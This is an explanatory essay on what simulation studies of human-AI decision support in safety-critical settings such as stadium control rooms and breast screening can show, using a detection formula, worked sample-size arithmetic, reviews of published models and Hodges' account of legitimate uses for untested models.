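# Simulation studies of human-AI decision support in safety-critical operations: what they can claim and when their results transfer

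## What are these simulation studies, and why do they rely on expert estimates?

In a stadium control room, a small staff watches over a crowd of tens of thousands using camera feeds, turnstile counts and radio contact with stewards. When too many people press towards one entrance, the staff must decide whether to close a gate, open another or send new arrivals round the building. Some control rooms now also have software that monitors the same feeds and warns of dangerous crowding before it forms. Simulation studies of human-AI decision support estimate how much safer such software would make an operation, often before anyone has installed it. The same question arises in cockpits, process plants and emergency call centres.

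The *operator* is the person who watches the operation and makes the decisions. *Decision support* is software that gives the operator alerts, predictions or recommendations but leaves the decision to them. The *venue* is the particular site where the software would be used, including its layout, staff, procedures and hazards.

Estimating the benefit of decision support depends on counting hazards, so "hazard" also needs a definition. Duives (2025), in *Crowd management solutions*, defines crowd safety as the absence of conditions in which people could lose physical control or consciousness. A crowd incident happens when somebody loses control, for instance by falling, and cannot recover. First the surroundings change, such as when a full train pulls in at a crowded platform, then the crowd's movement changes, and only then does anyone fall. An operator who closes a gate acts on the crowd's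 movement before anyone falls, which Duives calls regulating inflow. In the control-room example, a hazard is a build-up of crowding that will end in an incident unless somebody intervenes. Duives also warns that it is often hard to say when a situation stops being safe, so two observers can count different numbers of hazards on the same afternoon.

Noticing a hazard helps only if there is time left to act. *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, by Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, describes a concept that power-grid operators use called the "last time to decide", which is the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. If a crush at a gate would begin at 14:20, and closing the gate and turning people back takes six minutes, the last time to decide is 14:14. A warning at 14:16 would be correct but too late to prevent the crush.

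A model of this control room needs input numbers, called *parameters*, such as the chance that the operator acts on an alert. *Model structure* means the causes and links in the model, as distinct from its parameter values. For example, an operator may watch the screens less closely because the software also monitors them. Leaving that link out is a choice about structure, and estimating the remaining parameters more carefully will not restore it.

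### Three kinds of study

In a fully computational study, a program simulates the hazards, the software and the operator. The modelled operator is little more than a set of probabilities. In the worked example, an operator without support has an 80% chance of noticing each hazard in time, so the program randomly makes the operator miss one in five on average. Such a study estimates how many hazards the control room would catch if people and software behaved as the modeller assumes. Many of these studies use a stylised model, which is deliberately simplified to keep a few mechanisms and does not fit any one site. An ordinary laptop can simulate a million hazards quickly, which nearly eliminates random error but does not make the assumptions more accurate. What follows is mainly about these computational studies because they depend most on expert estimates.

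Simulator studies instead put real people in a mock control room and stage the hazards. They show what operators do with a given piece of software under the conditions of the experiment, so the researcher can measure how often people act on an alert rather than assume it. However, the setting is somewhat unrealistic. A participant who meets twenty hazards in an afternoon knows to expect them, and may watch the screens more closely than anyone does through a season of uneventful matches.

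A digital twin is a model of one particular site that is continuously updated with data from that site. Tech Times' *All 16 Stadiums, 16 Digital Twins* (2026) lists gate scans, camera data and system status as typical inputs for a stadium. The twin shows what is happening at the venue now. If it can also simulate ahead, it can predict what would happen over the next ten minutes if the operator closed Gate C. Twins are strongest at modelling the crowd and the building. A twin can track the density at every entrance without modelling the operator at all, so its accuracy is not evidence that anyone will respond properly to its warnings.

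Researchers can combine the three kinds of study. A simulator study might supply the response rate for a computational model, and a twin might supply a realistic crowd for a simulator. A reader who sees the claim "simulation shows that the software prevents 15% of incidents" should first find out which kind of study produced that figure, because in a purely computational study no person has responded to an alert.

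### Checking a model

Three words for checking a model sound alike and are easy to confuse.

*Verification* is checking that the program computes what its designers intended. For example, if they remove the decision-support software from the control-room model and set the operator's chance of noticing a hazard to 0.80, the simulated operator should notice about 80% of hazards. If the result is 64%, the code probably applies the 0.80 twice, an error they can find without knowing anything about stadiums.

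*Validation* is checking that a model is adequate for its stated purpose. When the purpose is prediction, that means comparing the model with data. For example, a stadium could ask reviewers to watch a season of recordings, count the hazards the operator missed, and compare that count with the model's prediction. A model might be adequate for ranking two alert designs but useless for predicting the number of injuries.

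*Model calibration* is adjusting a model's parameters until it reproduces observed data. Suppose the queue at Gate C clears in ten minutes in the simulation but took fifteen according to turnstile records. The modeller lowers the number of people who pass through the simulated gate each minute until the two times agree. Because the modeller forced that agreement, it doesn't test the model, and a fair test needs records from other matches.

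Verification needs only the program and its specification, but calibrating a model, or validating one meant for prediction, requires *field data* (measurements from the real operation). Very few such measurements exist for dangerous crowding.

### Why field data are scarce

Suppose a stadium wants to test at its own events whether the software helps. Operators without it notice 80% of hazards in time, and the stadium hopes the software will raise this to 84%. It plans to compare events where operators have the software with events where they do not. By convention, the test should have a 5% significance level, meaning a 5% chance of finding a difference if the software makes none, and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the hoped-for improvement if it is real.

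The standard approximation for the number of hazards $n$ in each arm is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.84 \times 0.16)}{(0.84 - 0.80)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.2944}{0.0016} \approx 1{,}443.$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. (The 0.84 matches the hoped-for 84% only by coincidence.) The bracket after them measures how much the results vary by chance, since each hazard is either noticed in time or missed. The denominator is the square of the difference the stadium wants to detect. It is the main reason the required sample is so large, because squaring a small difference makes it much smaller.

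A stadium with 30 events a year and one hazard per event would take 48 years to record the 1,443 hazards needed for one arm of a study. If it alternated between events with and without the software, it would need 96 years to fill both arms. The stadium would replace its software and staff, and probably its building, before the study ended.

A bigger improvement is much easier to detect. If the software raised timely detection from 80% to 90%, the same formula gives 196 hazards per arm, or six and a half years. Pooling venues also helps. Sixteen stadiums with 30 events each would supply enough hazards for one arm in three years. But the result would be an average across sixteen buildings and their staffs, so the manager of one stadium still couldn't tell whether it held there.

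Even these figures are optimistic, because they depend on somebody counting every hazard, including the ones the operator missed. A control-room log contains only what the operator noticed. If nobody spots crowding and it clears by itself, the log has no entry for it, so the stadium cannot calculate the 80% without an independent review of the recordings.

Field evidence may also be lacking because the system does not exist yet. Air traffic supervisors decide when to split or merge sectors of airspace, and according to Mussi and colleagues they have no integrated decision support for that task. Their paper sets out what such a system might do, but an unbuilt system has no field record. Where records do exist, venues, police forces and insurers may keep them confidential because a list of near misses could help people bringing claims. A proper comparison also means withholding the software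 at some events, which is hard to defend to the spectators there if the organisers already believe that it prevents injuries. Uncertainty about whether the software works is the reason for running a trial, but that is a hard argument to make to a safety officer.

So the modeller asks people who know the work. *Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for getting estimates from experts, along with how uncertain they are about them. For example, a researcher might separately ask several experienced control-room supervisors for a low, a central and a high estimate of the share of hazards an unaided operator notices, then combine the answers by a rule fixed in advance. Informal consultation lacks that structure and can be as little as a phone call to one supervisor who says "about 80%". A value of 0.80 looks the same in the finished model whichever method produced it.

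Experts help shape a study's scenarios as well as its parameters. Mussi and colleagues developed their scenarios in a joint workshop with power-grid operators from France and the Netherlands, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air traffic service. Such a workshop is a sensible way to learn which decisions operators face, who else has a say and how much time they have, all of which affect how a model is structured. But it does not establish how likely a dispatcher is to accept a machine's suggestion during a difficult shift.

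### The digital twins of the 2026 World Cup

Venues have started using digital twins without waiting for such numbers. Before the 2026 men's football World Cup, Technology Magazine (2026) reported that FIFA, the sport's governing body, was using "hyper-accurate virtual maps of all 16 stadiums" from the computer company Lenovo to track crowd flow, security deployments and technical systems in real time. In the magazine's illustration, which is close to the control-room example, officials use the map to spot a bottleneck forming at a gate in Atlanta before it becomes a problem. Tech Times repeated the count of 16 and added that the twins turn crowd safety "from reaction into prevention".

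FIFA and Lenovo were more restrained. In its announcement at the CES trade show in January, Lenovo (2026) wrote that its technologies, including "digital twins" of venues, would help FIFA monitor situations in and around the venues, but it gave no number of stadiums. Computer Weekly's *Lenovo taps AI and digital twins to power World Cup 2026* (2026) also described replicas for monitoring crowds, while Data Centre Magazine (2026) reported that organisers could use them to simulate conditions as well as monitor them. The difference matters because a twin that only displays the present is a form of decision support, and somebody would still have to study whether it helps.

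FIFA (2026) describes a different layer of its operation, the Tournament Operations Centre in Miami, which it presented on 5 June, a week before the opening match. FIFA called the centre "the central decision-support layer above venue level", which puts its staff a step away from the person who closes a gate. The centre includes an Intelligent Command Centre, developed with Lenovo, that joins up databases FIFA's departments had kept apart. Lenovo said at a briefing that the command centre would take in data from venues, weather systems and transport networks (Chng, 2026, *AI, digital twins and other technologies set to power World Cup 2026*). A separate navigation tool could send evacuation routes to spectators' phones. According to Axios' *The World Cup's AI assist* (2026), one purpose of the command centre was to spot a long line at a gate and redirect people before it got worse.

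The evidence for deployment is therefore uneven. FIFA itself described the command centre, but its June account does not mention the venue twins. The evidence for the twins is the supplier's statement of what it would provide, and the figure of 16 comes from the trade press.

The broadcasting and refereeing technology was better evaluated than the crowd-management technology. FIFA (2026) stated in January that it had tested the 3D player avatars for offside decisions during a match at the Intercontinental Cup and had trialled the referee's body camera at the Club World Cup. In its June press release, Lenovo stated that its stabilised camera picture had up to 50% less motion distortion, but it gave no figure for its claim that its navigation systems "reduce congestion". After the tournament, Компьютерное Обозрение's *Як інфраструктура FIFA витримала найбільший чемпіонат світу з футболу в історії*,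 a Ukrainian trade article on how FIFA's infrastructure had coped, gave service availability as 99.99% across more than 600 sites. That figure measures whether the systems were running, and an operator can overlook a queue even when the dashboard is working.

None of these accounts reports how many hazards operators noticed in time, with or without the twins, though FIFA or Lenovo may have unpublished figures. The tournament was also probably too small to show whether the twins helped. If each of its 104 matches had produced one hazard and the software had been switched off for half of them, there would have been 52 hazards with the twins and 52 without. If operators noticed 80% of hazards in time without the twins, the smallest improvement this comparison could detect with the usual statistical power would be a rise to roughly 97%.

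## How does a stylised model turn assumptions about people into a safety result?

In the simplest model of the stadium control room, a hazard can end well in two ways. Either the operator notices it unaided, or the operator misses it, the software raises an alert and the operator acts on that alert. Four numbers determine how often this happens:

- The *own-detection rate*, $h$, is the chance that an operator without support notices a hazard in time. It is 0.80 in the worked example.
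- The *catch rate*, $c$, is the chance that the software alerts in time to a hazard the operator has missed.
- The *response rate*, $r$, is the chance that the operator acts correctly on such an alert.
- The *vigilance loss*, $d$, is the fall in the operator's own-detection rate caused by having the software.

The chance of timely detection with support, $P$, is then

$$P = (h - d) + (1 - h + d) \cdot c \cdot r.$$

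The first bracket is the share of hazards the operator still notices unaided. The second is the share the operator misses, including both the hazards they would have missed anyway and those they now miss because of the software. The control room recovers a fraction $c \cdot r$ of these missed hazards. The two rates multiply because a rescue needs both an alert and an operator who acts on it.

A simulation of a million hazards with the same four numbers would land within about a tenth of a percentage point of the formula.

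### Changing one assumption at a time

The table keeps $h$ at 0.80 and makes the other assumptions less favourable one by one.

| Assumption | $c$ | $r$ | $d$ | Timely detection | Missed per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | n/a | n/a | n/a | 80.0% | 200 |
| The software catches 70% of the operator's misses, and the operator acts on every alert | 0.70 | 1 | 0 | 94.0% | 60 |
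| The operator acts on only 60% of those alerts | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0 | 88.4% | 116 |
| People and software tend to miss the same hazards | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0 | 84.2% | 158 |
| The operator also watches less closely | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 79.5% | 205 |

Between the second row and the third, the software stays exactly the same. The operator ignores or mishandles four alerts in ten, and that alone nearly doubles the number of missed hazards. (The 0.60 is an assumption, not a measurement.)

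In the last row, the stadium control room does slightly worse than it did without the software. Out of 1,000 hazards, the software catches 42 that an unaided operator would have missed. But the operator now overlooks 60 that an unaided operator would have noticed, and the software catches only about 13 of those. The other 47 or so go undetected, so the control room catches about five fewer hazards overall.

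How much each assumption matters depends on the others. Halving the catch rate worsens the safety result by 4.2 percentage points when the operator acts on 60% of alerts, but would worsen it by 7 points if the operator acted on all of them. A modeller who reports that shared blind spots worsen the result by four points is therefore also making a claim about the response rate.

### How much vigilance can the operator lose?

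The software helps if $P$ is greater than $h$. Putting the formula into that inequality and cancelling $h$ gives

$$(1 - h) \cdot c \cdot r > d \cdot (1 - c \cdot r).$$

The left side is the gain from hazards the operator would have missed anyway. The right side is the loss from hazards the operator newly overlooks and the software fails to recover. Dividing by $1 - c \cdot r$ gives the break-even condition:

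$$d < \frac{c \cdot r \cdot (1 - h)}{1 - c \cdot r}.$$

With $c \cdot r = 0.70$, as in the most favourable row of the table, the break-even vigilance loss is 0.467. The operator's own-detection rate could fall from 80% to 33% before the software stopped providing a net benefit, so a modeller with those numbers could reasonably ignore vigilance. The break-even loss falls to 0.145 with $c \cdot r = 0.42$ and to 0.053 with $c \cdot r = 0.21$. In that last case, the whole benefit is lost if the operator goes from noticing 80 hazards in 100 to noticing 74.

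A stadium would struggle to detect such a small fall in its own records. By the sample-size formula used earlier for the stadium trial, detecting a drop of 5.3 points takes about 970 hazards, or 32 years of events, in each arm. The break-even loss also shrinks as operators get better, because they miss fewer hazards that the software could rescue. If $h$ were 0.90 and $c \cdot r$ stayed at 0.21, it would be 0.027, or 2.7 points.

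### Do people and software miss the same hazards?

The 94% in the table also appears in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), which argues that AI can make laboratories safer even if it often fails to spot hazards, because it only has to catch what a person misses. Radpour multiplies the two miss rates. A researcher who identifies 80% of hazards misses 20%, an AI with 70% accuracy misses 30%, and 30% of 20% is 6%, which leaves 94% "final system reliability". For a tired researcher on a night shift who identifies only 50%, the same AI raises the total to 85%, a gain of 35 points compared with 14 for the first researcher.

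The 70% figure relates to a laboratory-safety benchmark that used it as the pass mark for identifying hazards. Radpour reports that current models did not exceed it, and gives no source for the 80% or the 50%. These baselines matter because the gain is proportional to the share of hazards that people miss, so assuming a worse researcher makes the AI look better. Radpour also notes that the benefit depends on whether people act on the AI's prompts, but leaves this out of the calculation, which amounts to setting $r = 1$ and $d = 0$ in the notation of the stadium example.

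Multiplying the miss rates also assumes *independence*, meaning that the software is no more likely to miss a hazard when the operator has missed it. Radpour expects largely uncorrelated errors because an AI does not get tired or develop tunnel vision. That difference removes one cause of shared errors, but some hazards are harder to see for both a rested person and a machine, so their errors can still be correlated.

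In the stadium example, say that 200 of every 1,000 hazards develop where a roof strut blocks the camera's view. The operator misses 180 of these and 20 of the 800 in plain view, and so detects 80% overall. The software misses 70% of the obstructed hazards and 20% of the others, so it detects 700 of the 1,000 and its supplier can truthfully advertise 70%. Of the 200 hazards the operator missed, the software catches 30% of the 180 obstructed ones and 80% of the other 20. That makes 70 hazards, a catch rate of 0.35, which is half the advertised figure. The rate is lower because the operator and the software both miss more hazards where the view is blocked, even though neither's errors influence the other's.

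Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out the general version for a tool that marks suspicious features on breast X-rays. They wrote the chance that both miss as the product of the two miss rates plus a *covariance*, which measures how far the cases that are hard for the reader are also hard for the tool:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{tool misses}) \cdot P(\text{reader misses}) + \text{covariance}.$$

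In the stadium example, the product is 0.06 and the covariance is 0.07, so the person and the software both miss 13% of hazards. The covariance can also be negative, if the software is good at what people find hard. Strigini and colleagues did not expect it to be zero and were unsure whether anyone could estimate it in practice.

They also doubted that readers would behave the same way with the tool as without it. Instead, they used just two conditional failure rates: how often the reader fails when the tool succeeds, and how often the reader fails when the tool fails. This requires no assumption about independence or vigilance, but it does require data from people already using the tool. In a numerical example with realistic but invented values, cutting the tool's misses tenfold on the easy 90% of cases lowered the overall failure rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers did nearly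 as well on those cases when the tool failed as when it succeeded. The same improvement on the difficult 10% lowered it to 17.1%.

Breast screening has since provided some real evidence on shared misses. *Retrospective evaluation of a CE-marked AI system, including 1,017,208 mammography screening examinations* compared an AI's risk scores with the outcomes at ten Norwegian breast centres. The 10% of examinations with the highest scores included 93% of the cancers that radiologists found at screening, but only 38% of the interval cancers, which were found between screenings. A hospital that used 93% as its catch rate would badly overestimate what the AI could add.

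The 38% is also an imperfect measure of the AI's catch rate, because some interval cancers were not visible at the time of screening. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the images for 46 interval cancers and classed 41% as true negatives. If the same proportion held in Norway, and every interval cancer the AI ranked highly was among the other 59%, the AI's catch rate on visible cancers would be about 64%. This estimate is generous and relies on a small sample and a different type of X-ray, but it is still far below 93%.

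Without such data, a modeller can borrow a rule from nuclear safety. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), a 1983 handbook method, raises the chance of a second error after a first one according to five levels of dependence. If the second action alone would fail with probability $k$, "high" dependence raises this to $(1 + k)/2$. For software that misses 30% of hazards, this gives a miss rate of 65%, or the catch rate of 0.35 in the stadium table. The catch rate would be 0.60 under "moderate" dependence, $(1 + 6k)/7$, and 0.665 under "low" dependence, $(1 + 19k)/20$.

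These equations describe successive human actions, so they apply to an operator and a piece of software only by analogy. The evidence for them is also thin. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* (Yang and Park, 2026) reports that the handbook's creators chose the levels without a documented technical basis and recommended revising them, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated the dependence between eight pairs of actions by student operators in a simplified nuclear simulator. Their estimates ranged from 20% to 100%, on a scale where "high" is 50%, but each came from only one or two trials in which both actions failed.

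### What the formula leaves out

The formula omits false alarms. Software that sounded an alarm all day would have a catch rate of 1, and with $r = 1$ it would score perfectly in the model. In a real control room, false alarms can easily outnumber genuine ones. Suppose the software checks twelve entrances every five minutes during a three-hour event, for a total of 432 checks. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per check, it raises about four false alarms. If there is one hazard per event and the software has a 70% chance of detecting it, only about one alert in seven is genuine. An operator may well stop responding to such alerts, so $r$ should depend on the false-alarm rate, but the formula treats it as constant.

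The same goes for time pressure, learning, trust and teamwork. All four rates are the same on a quiet afternoon as in the last ten minutes before kick-off, and the same in the first week as in the third year. The model also has only one operator, although closing a gate may require a supervisor's approval and a steward close enough to do it. More elaborate models can include these things, but each addition needs its own numbers.

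**Queueing models** add time pressure by describing tasks that arrive at random and wait for people with limited time. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models office work in which AI produces a quick draft, a person reviews it, and any errors the reviewer misses come back later as extra work. In the paper's example, a task takes an hour of human attention by hand and an average of 51 minutes with AI, but the AI-assisted times vary much more because a few tasks need lengthy corrections. When an average of one task arrives every two hours, the paper's formula gives an average wait of 33 minutes by hand and 42 minutes with AI, even though the average task is shorter. AI reduces the wait only when the team is busier, with more than about 0.76 tasks arriving per hour.

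Bartolucci and Vivo's result about checking matters more for a control room. When work piles up, each minute spent reviewing one draft delays everything behind it, so a rational reviewer checks fewer drafts. In one illustration, as risky drafts became more common, the reviewer's threshold for checking a draft rose from an 11% chance of error to 33%. The equivalent in a stadium is a response rate that falls on the busiest nights, when hazards are probably most frequent. To get this result, the two researchers needed about a dozen quantities, including the reviewer's skill and the losses caused by delays and by errors that get through. They warn that AI benchmark scores do not translate directly into these quantities.

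**Agent-based models** simulate many individuals who follow rules and react to each other. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who repeatedly choose to solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or check it. They update their trust from experience and can see what their peers do. As Biswas made people more influenced by seeing others accept answers unchecked, the share of choices that involved checking fell from 29% to 0.2%. A model with a constant response rate or vigilance loss could not produce this drop. But Biswas had to specify how demanding solving and checking are, how skilled people are, how fast trust changes and how strongly peers matter. Biswas presents the results as qualitative hypotheses, not forecasts.

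Agents can also represent the crowd. *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) simulated 12,278 people at a real stadium. It gives a range for each of seven parameters that describe how people leave and walk, such as 1.0 to 1.6 metres per second for average desired speed. Testing every combination of only three values per parameter would take 2,187 runs, even without an operator in the model.

**System-dynamics models** follow totals or averages that feed back on each other over time. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use this approach for the loss of skill. Their equation for human capability $H$ (a different quantity from the own-detection rate $h$) is

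$$\frac{dH}{dt} = \alpha (H + \varepsilon)(1 - H)(1 - D) - \beta H D,$$

where $D$ is the share of work people hand over to AI. The first term is learning, which happens only on the work people still do themselves. The second is forgetting, which speeds up as they hand over more. The small number $\varepsilon$ lets people relearn a skill they have almost lost. A second equation makes people delegate more when the AI is better than they are and when others delegate.

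In such a model the vigilance loss grows with time, and the forgetting rate $\beta$ determines how fast. Park and colleagues estimated $\beta$ at 0.02 per week for doctors performing colonoscopies and 0.002 per month for airline pilots. If the stadium operator hands over all monitoring and the own-detection rate falls in proportion to skill, $d$ would reach 0.06 in about four weeks at the doctors' rate and in 39 months at the pilots' rate. Nobody knows which profession's rate is closer to a stadium operator's. Both estimates are also weak, because each is calibrated to a single observed decline. Park and colleagues acknowledge that such a fit has "zero degrees of freedom", so the model was almost certain to match the data. They also fitted it to 102 national mathematics scores from 15 countries, but doing mathematics is very different from watching a crowd.

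### Three more published models

In *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense*, Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi (2026) modelled three layers of software that detect cyberattacks, followed by a human analyst who reviews some of the alerts. Raising the share of alerts reviewed from 12% to 100% cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also lowered the attack detection rate from 97.1% to 88.5%. They concluded that full human review is not optimal for detection.

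The parameters are illustrative, as the paper states, and the layers are independent, but the result depends mainly on what happens to an alert that nobody reviews. Aljumaily and colleagues assume that the automatic response to such an alert succeeds 100% of the time, while the analyst correctly handles 90% of attacks, so more review must lower detection. If the automatic response worked only 80% of the time, the same equation would give about 80% detection with 12% review and 88.5% with full review, reversing the conclusion. In the stadium, the software cannot close a gate, so an unreviewed alert achieves nothing, and detection would be about 11% with 12% review. Aljumaily and colleagues list the assumed 100% success rate among their limitations and say that a less reliable automatic response would favour more human review.

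They also recommend reviewing some but not all alerts, but the simulation does not support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, so for any fixed costs of a missed attack, a false alarm and an analyst's time, the best choice is to review everything or nothing, unless the two tie.

An older model is closer to a safety-critical control room. Venger and Dozortsev (2023), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, simulated an operator of an industrial process that drifts at random and causes a catastrophe if it crosses a limit. An AI looks two steps ahead and warns the operator, who can carry on, stop the process or take one more step to gather information. They chose all the point values and error rates themselves. For example, stopping deducts 200 points, while correctly dismissing a false alarm earns 100. They set the AI to signal 30% of the time regardless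 of danger, because trainees on simulators need practice at recognising false alarms.

The more Venger and Dozortsev's simulated operator trusts the AI not to miss anything, the more risk the operator also accepts when there is no alarm. Complete trust worked well when threats were rare and the AI never missed one. In a harder scenario, threats were more frequent, the AI could miss them, and the operator judged the process less accurately. Complete trust then led to 0.11 accidents per 1,000 steps even with the most cautious settings tested, more than twice the permitted 0.05. Accidents fell to the permitted level only when Venger and Dozortsev reduced trust to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The catch rate and the vigilance loss are separate inputs in the stadium formula, but this model suggests that they are linked and that relying on silence is most dangerous when the software misses a lot.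 But the simulated operator follows fixed rules and never learns from a missed alarm. Venger and Dozortsev planned experiments with people as the next stage.

The most detailed of these models, presented in *When is using AI the rational choice?* (Lehner and Yeo, 2025), has 42 parameters. Lehner and Yeo built it at MITRE, an American research organisation, to study why institutions might reject AI that improves decisions. Their main example is a clinic that uses AI to detect cancer. The model represents false alarms, explanations, workload and five ways of combining a person's judgement with the AI's. It also has a setting for "complementarity", or how often the person and the AI make different judgements, so users can vary independence instead of assuming it. In one of their examples, a person and an AI are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, at least one of them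 is right in 91% of cases, but the final decision is only that accurate if the person always knows which one to believe.

The main result is that AI can benefit patients while making the clinic worse off. In a calculation with illustrative numbers, the value of the medical outcomes rises from 0.18 without AI to 0.40 with it. Lehner and Yeo then subtract 0.25, mostly for cases where the clinician would have found a cancer without the AI but missed it with the AI. These correspond to the 47 hazards the stadium lost. They make up only 1% of cases, but Lehner and Yeo assume that a review discovers 80% of them and that each discovery lowers the clinic's total by 30 units through lawsuits and professional censure. The clinic gets little credit when the AI prevents an error, because hardly anyone investigates a correct diagnosis. The clinic's total comes to 0.15, so it would rationally reject the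 AI.

This conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 30 units, which Lehner and Yeo support with a plausible argument but no data. At 26 units, the total would be 0.184 and the clinic should adopt the AI. In their simulations, changing how people use the AI also reversed the result. The AI made the clinic worse off when it settled all the cases it was confident about and often disagreed with the clinician, but better off when it could settle only the positive ones and left every negative reading to the clinician.

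## What can a model that has not been tested against data legitimately show?

In the clinic model, lowering one assumed penalty from 30 units to 26 changed the recommendation from rejecting the AI to adopting it, and no data supported either figure. Whether such a model is useful depends on what people conclude from it. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges, 1991) made this argument about military models, many of them from RAND, the research organisation where Hodges worked.

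Hodges calls a model "bad" if an analyst finds it realistic enough to use but data contradict it, some part of it is grossly implausible, or it is conjectural, meaning that no data clearly support or contradict it. The control-room formula is bad in the last two ways, because its rates are conjectural and it is implausible that an operator would respond to alerts equally well however many of them are false.

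He then lists six legitimate uses for bad models, each with its own test. The table adds stadium examples to his list.

| Use | Stadium example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping data in order | Staff record turnstile counts more carefully because the model needs them | The model summarises the data correctly, or the records become more accurate |
| Running part of an automatic system | A crude crowd model decides when to open extra turnstiles | Queues get shorter in practice |
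| Arguing *a fortiori* ("with even stronger reason") | The software loses to extra stewards even on assumptions that flatter it | The three conditions set out below hold |
| Helping people think | A simulated blind spot prompts someone to check what the cameras miss | People get good ideas for the money, and confirm them by other means |
| Selling an idea | A demonstration shows managers how software could cover an operator's lapses | The demonstration conveys the idea, and the presenter has other grounds for believing in the benefits |
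| Training | A simulator stages far more hazards than a real match | Trainees go on to behave as the trainers intended |

Most of these tests do not require the model to resemble reality. RAND's DRIVE program, for example, scheduled repairs of aircraft parts for the US Air Force. It assumed that parts fail more predictably than decades of data showed, yet early results from one depot suggested that it scheduled repairs as claimed. Hodges had no objection as long as somebody measured the results at the depot, but he did object to testing such a system in a simulation that shares its assumptions, because that is the easiest test it could be given. A stadium supplier would make the same mistake if it tested crowd-prediction software on a simulated crowd that moves exactly as the software assumes.

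Hodges is harsher about models that supposedly provide insight. When a bad model produces a surprising result, its users learn first about their own assumptions, and they learn something about the world only if they then go and look. He suggests, not entirely seriously, that a research team could pay his 15-year-old nephew to write numbers on blank briefing charts, then keep the charts it could plausibly explain. The team would be in the same logical position as if a combat model had produced them.

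### Rejecting the software without knowing the true rates

The *a fortiori* argument is the most useful of the six for a stadium because it can support a decision. Suppose the stadium can spend the same money on the software or on extra stewards, and that reviewers have measured timely detection with the extra stewards at 95%. With settings that favour the software ($c = 0.70$, $r = 1$, $d = 0$), the control-room formula gives 94%. Hodges divides the argument into three parts:

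1. If condition X were true, option A would be best. Here X is the set of favourable settings and A is the stewards, who win by 95% to 94%. This part needs only correct arithmetic, and nobody has to believe X.
2. X is a limit on the real situation. The software's true rates must be no better than the favourable settings.
3. Reality's departures from X favour A. Wherever the real control room differs from the favourable settings, the difference must count against the software.

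If all three hold, the stewards are preferable whatever the true catch rate, response rate and vigilance loss turn out to be.

The limit on the response rate needs no evidence, since nobody can act correctly on more than 100% of alerts, but the other limits do. A supplier's advertised detection rate of 70% does not cap the catch rate at 0.70, because the software may be unusually good at detecting the hazards the operator misses. At a catch rate of 0.75, the software would match the stewards. It would also match them if having it made the operator more watchful, raising the operator's own detection rate from 80% to just over 83%. The same would be true if the operator's rate had been that high all along, so the stadium also needs a sound estimate of that rate, $h$.

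The stewards' 95% is uncertain too. If reviewers calculated it from 200 hazards, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 92% to 98%, which includes the software's 94%. Narrowing the interval to one point either side would take about 1,800 hazards. The argument would be much easier to make if the gap between the stewards and the software were wider. For example, if the stewards had dealt with 198 of the 200 hazards in time, the lower end of the interval would be about 96%, which is above the software's 94%.

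The formula gives a lower result if the real $c$ or $r$ is lower than assumed, or the real $d$ is higher. Hodges accepts this kind of check only if unknown parameter values are the model's sole fault. The control-room formula also leaves things out, and those omissions need a separate argument. False alarms would take up the operator's time, which counts against the software. But a log of past alerts might help the stadium's managers decide which entrance to rebuild, and anyone who favors the stewards would have to show that this benefit is small.

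JANUS, a combat simulation, assumed that new weapons worked as advertised. RAND analysts therefore reasoned that a weapon that did badly in the simulation would probably do worse in battle. A poor result could justify rejecting a weapon, but a good result could not show that it was worth buying.

The stadium's 94% has the same limitation, because it assumes conditions favourable to the software. The true figure could be 79.5%, as in the least favourable row of the earlier table, or lower. An *a fortiori* argument for buying the software would have to show that it still outperforms the operator alone under settings at least as bad as reality. If measurements showed that the catch rate was at least 0.60, the response rate at least 0.70 and the vigilance loss at most 0.05, timely detection would be at least 85.5%, compared with 80% for the operator alone. Those limits have to be measured, because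 the limits that hold by definition are not enough. The response rate cannot be above 1, which is useful in arguing against the software, but knowing that it cannot be below 0 does not help in arguing for it.

The rejection shows only that the stewards are a better use of the same money. A stadium that already has them might still gain from adding the software. Hodges also thought such arguments worked best with small models, because every unknown parameter needs a limit in the right direction. The control-room formula has four parameters, and the clinic model has 42.

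### What is the model for?

Hodges judges a model by its use, and the same idea applies to more than bad models. A simulation can serve at least seven purposes, three of which are empirical, meaning that the model must have a definite relationship to observations. *Prediction* is reliably anticipating something the modeller does not yet know, such as how many hazards operators will miss next season. *Explanation* is tracing a possible chain of causes for something observed, such as a rise in missed hazards after the software arrived. *Description* is recording what matters about a particular case, such as how one stadium's staff handled one bad evening, without claiming that other stadiums are similar.

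The other four purposes do not require the model to match any observations. *Theoretical exposition* shows how a set of mechanisms behaves in general, as the break-even formula for vigilance loss does. An *illustration* makes an idea clear with an example, such as the table row in which the software makes things slightly worse. An *analogy* is a looser aid to thought, such as picturing the operator and the software as two nets with holes in different places. In *social learning*, people build a model together to find out where their views differ. A safety officer and a police commander might discover that each expects the other to order a gate closed.

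A model that serves one purpose well needs a separate justification for another. Suppose a supplier uses a simulated detection rate of 94% to illustrate how two imperfect detectors can complement each other, and a manager then copies it into the budget as a prediction for next season. An illustration only has to be clear, but a model used for prediction should have succeeded repeatedly on data its makers had not seen. Even a model that explains last season's missed hazards well may have been fitted to quirks of that season, so it still needs testing on the next one.

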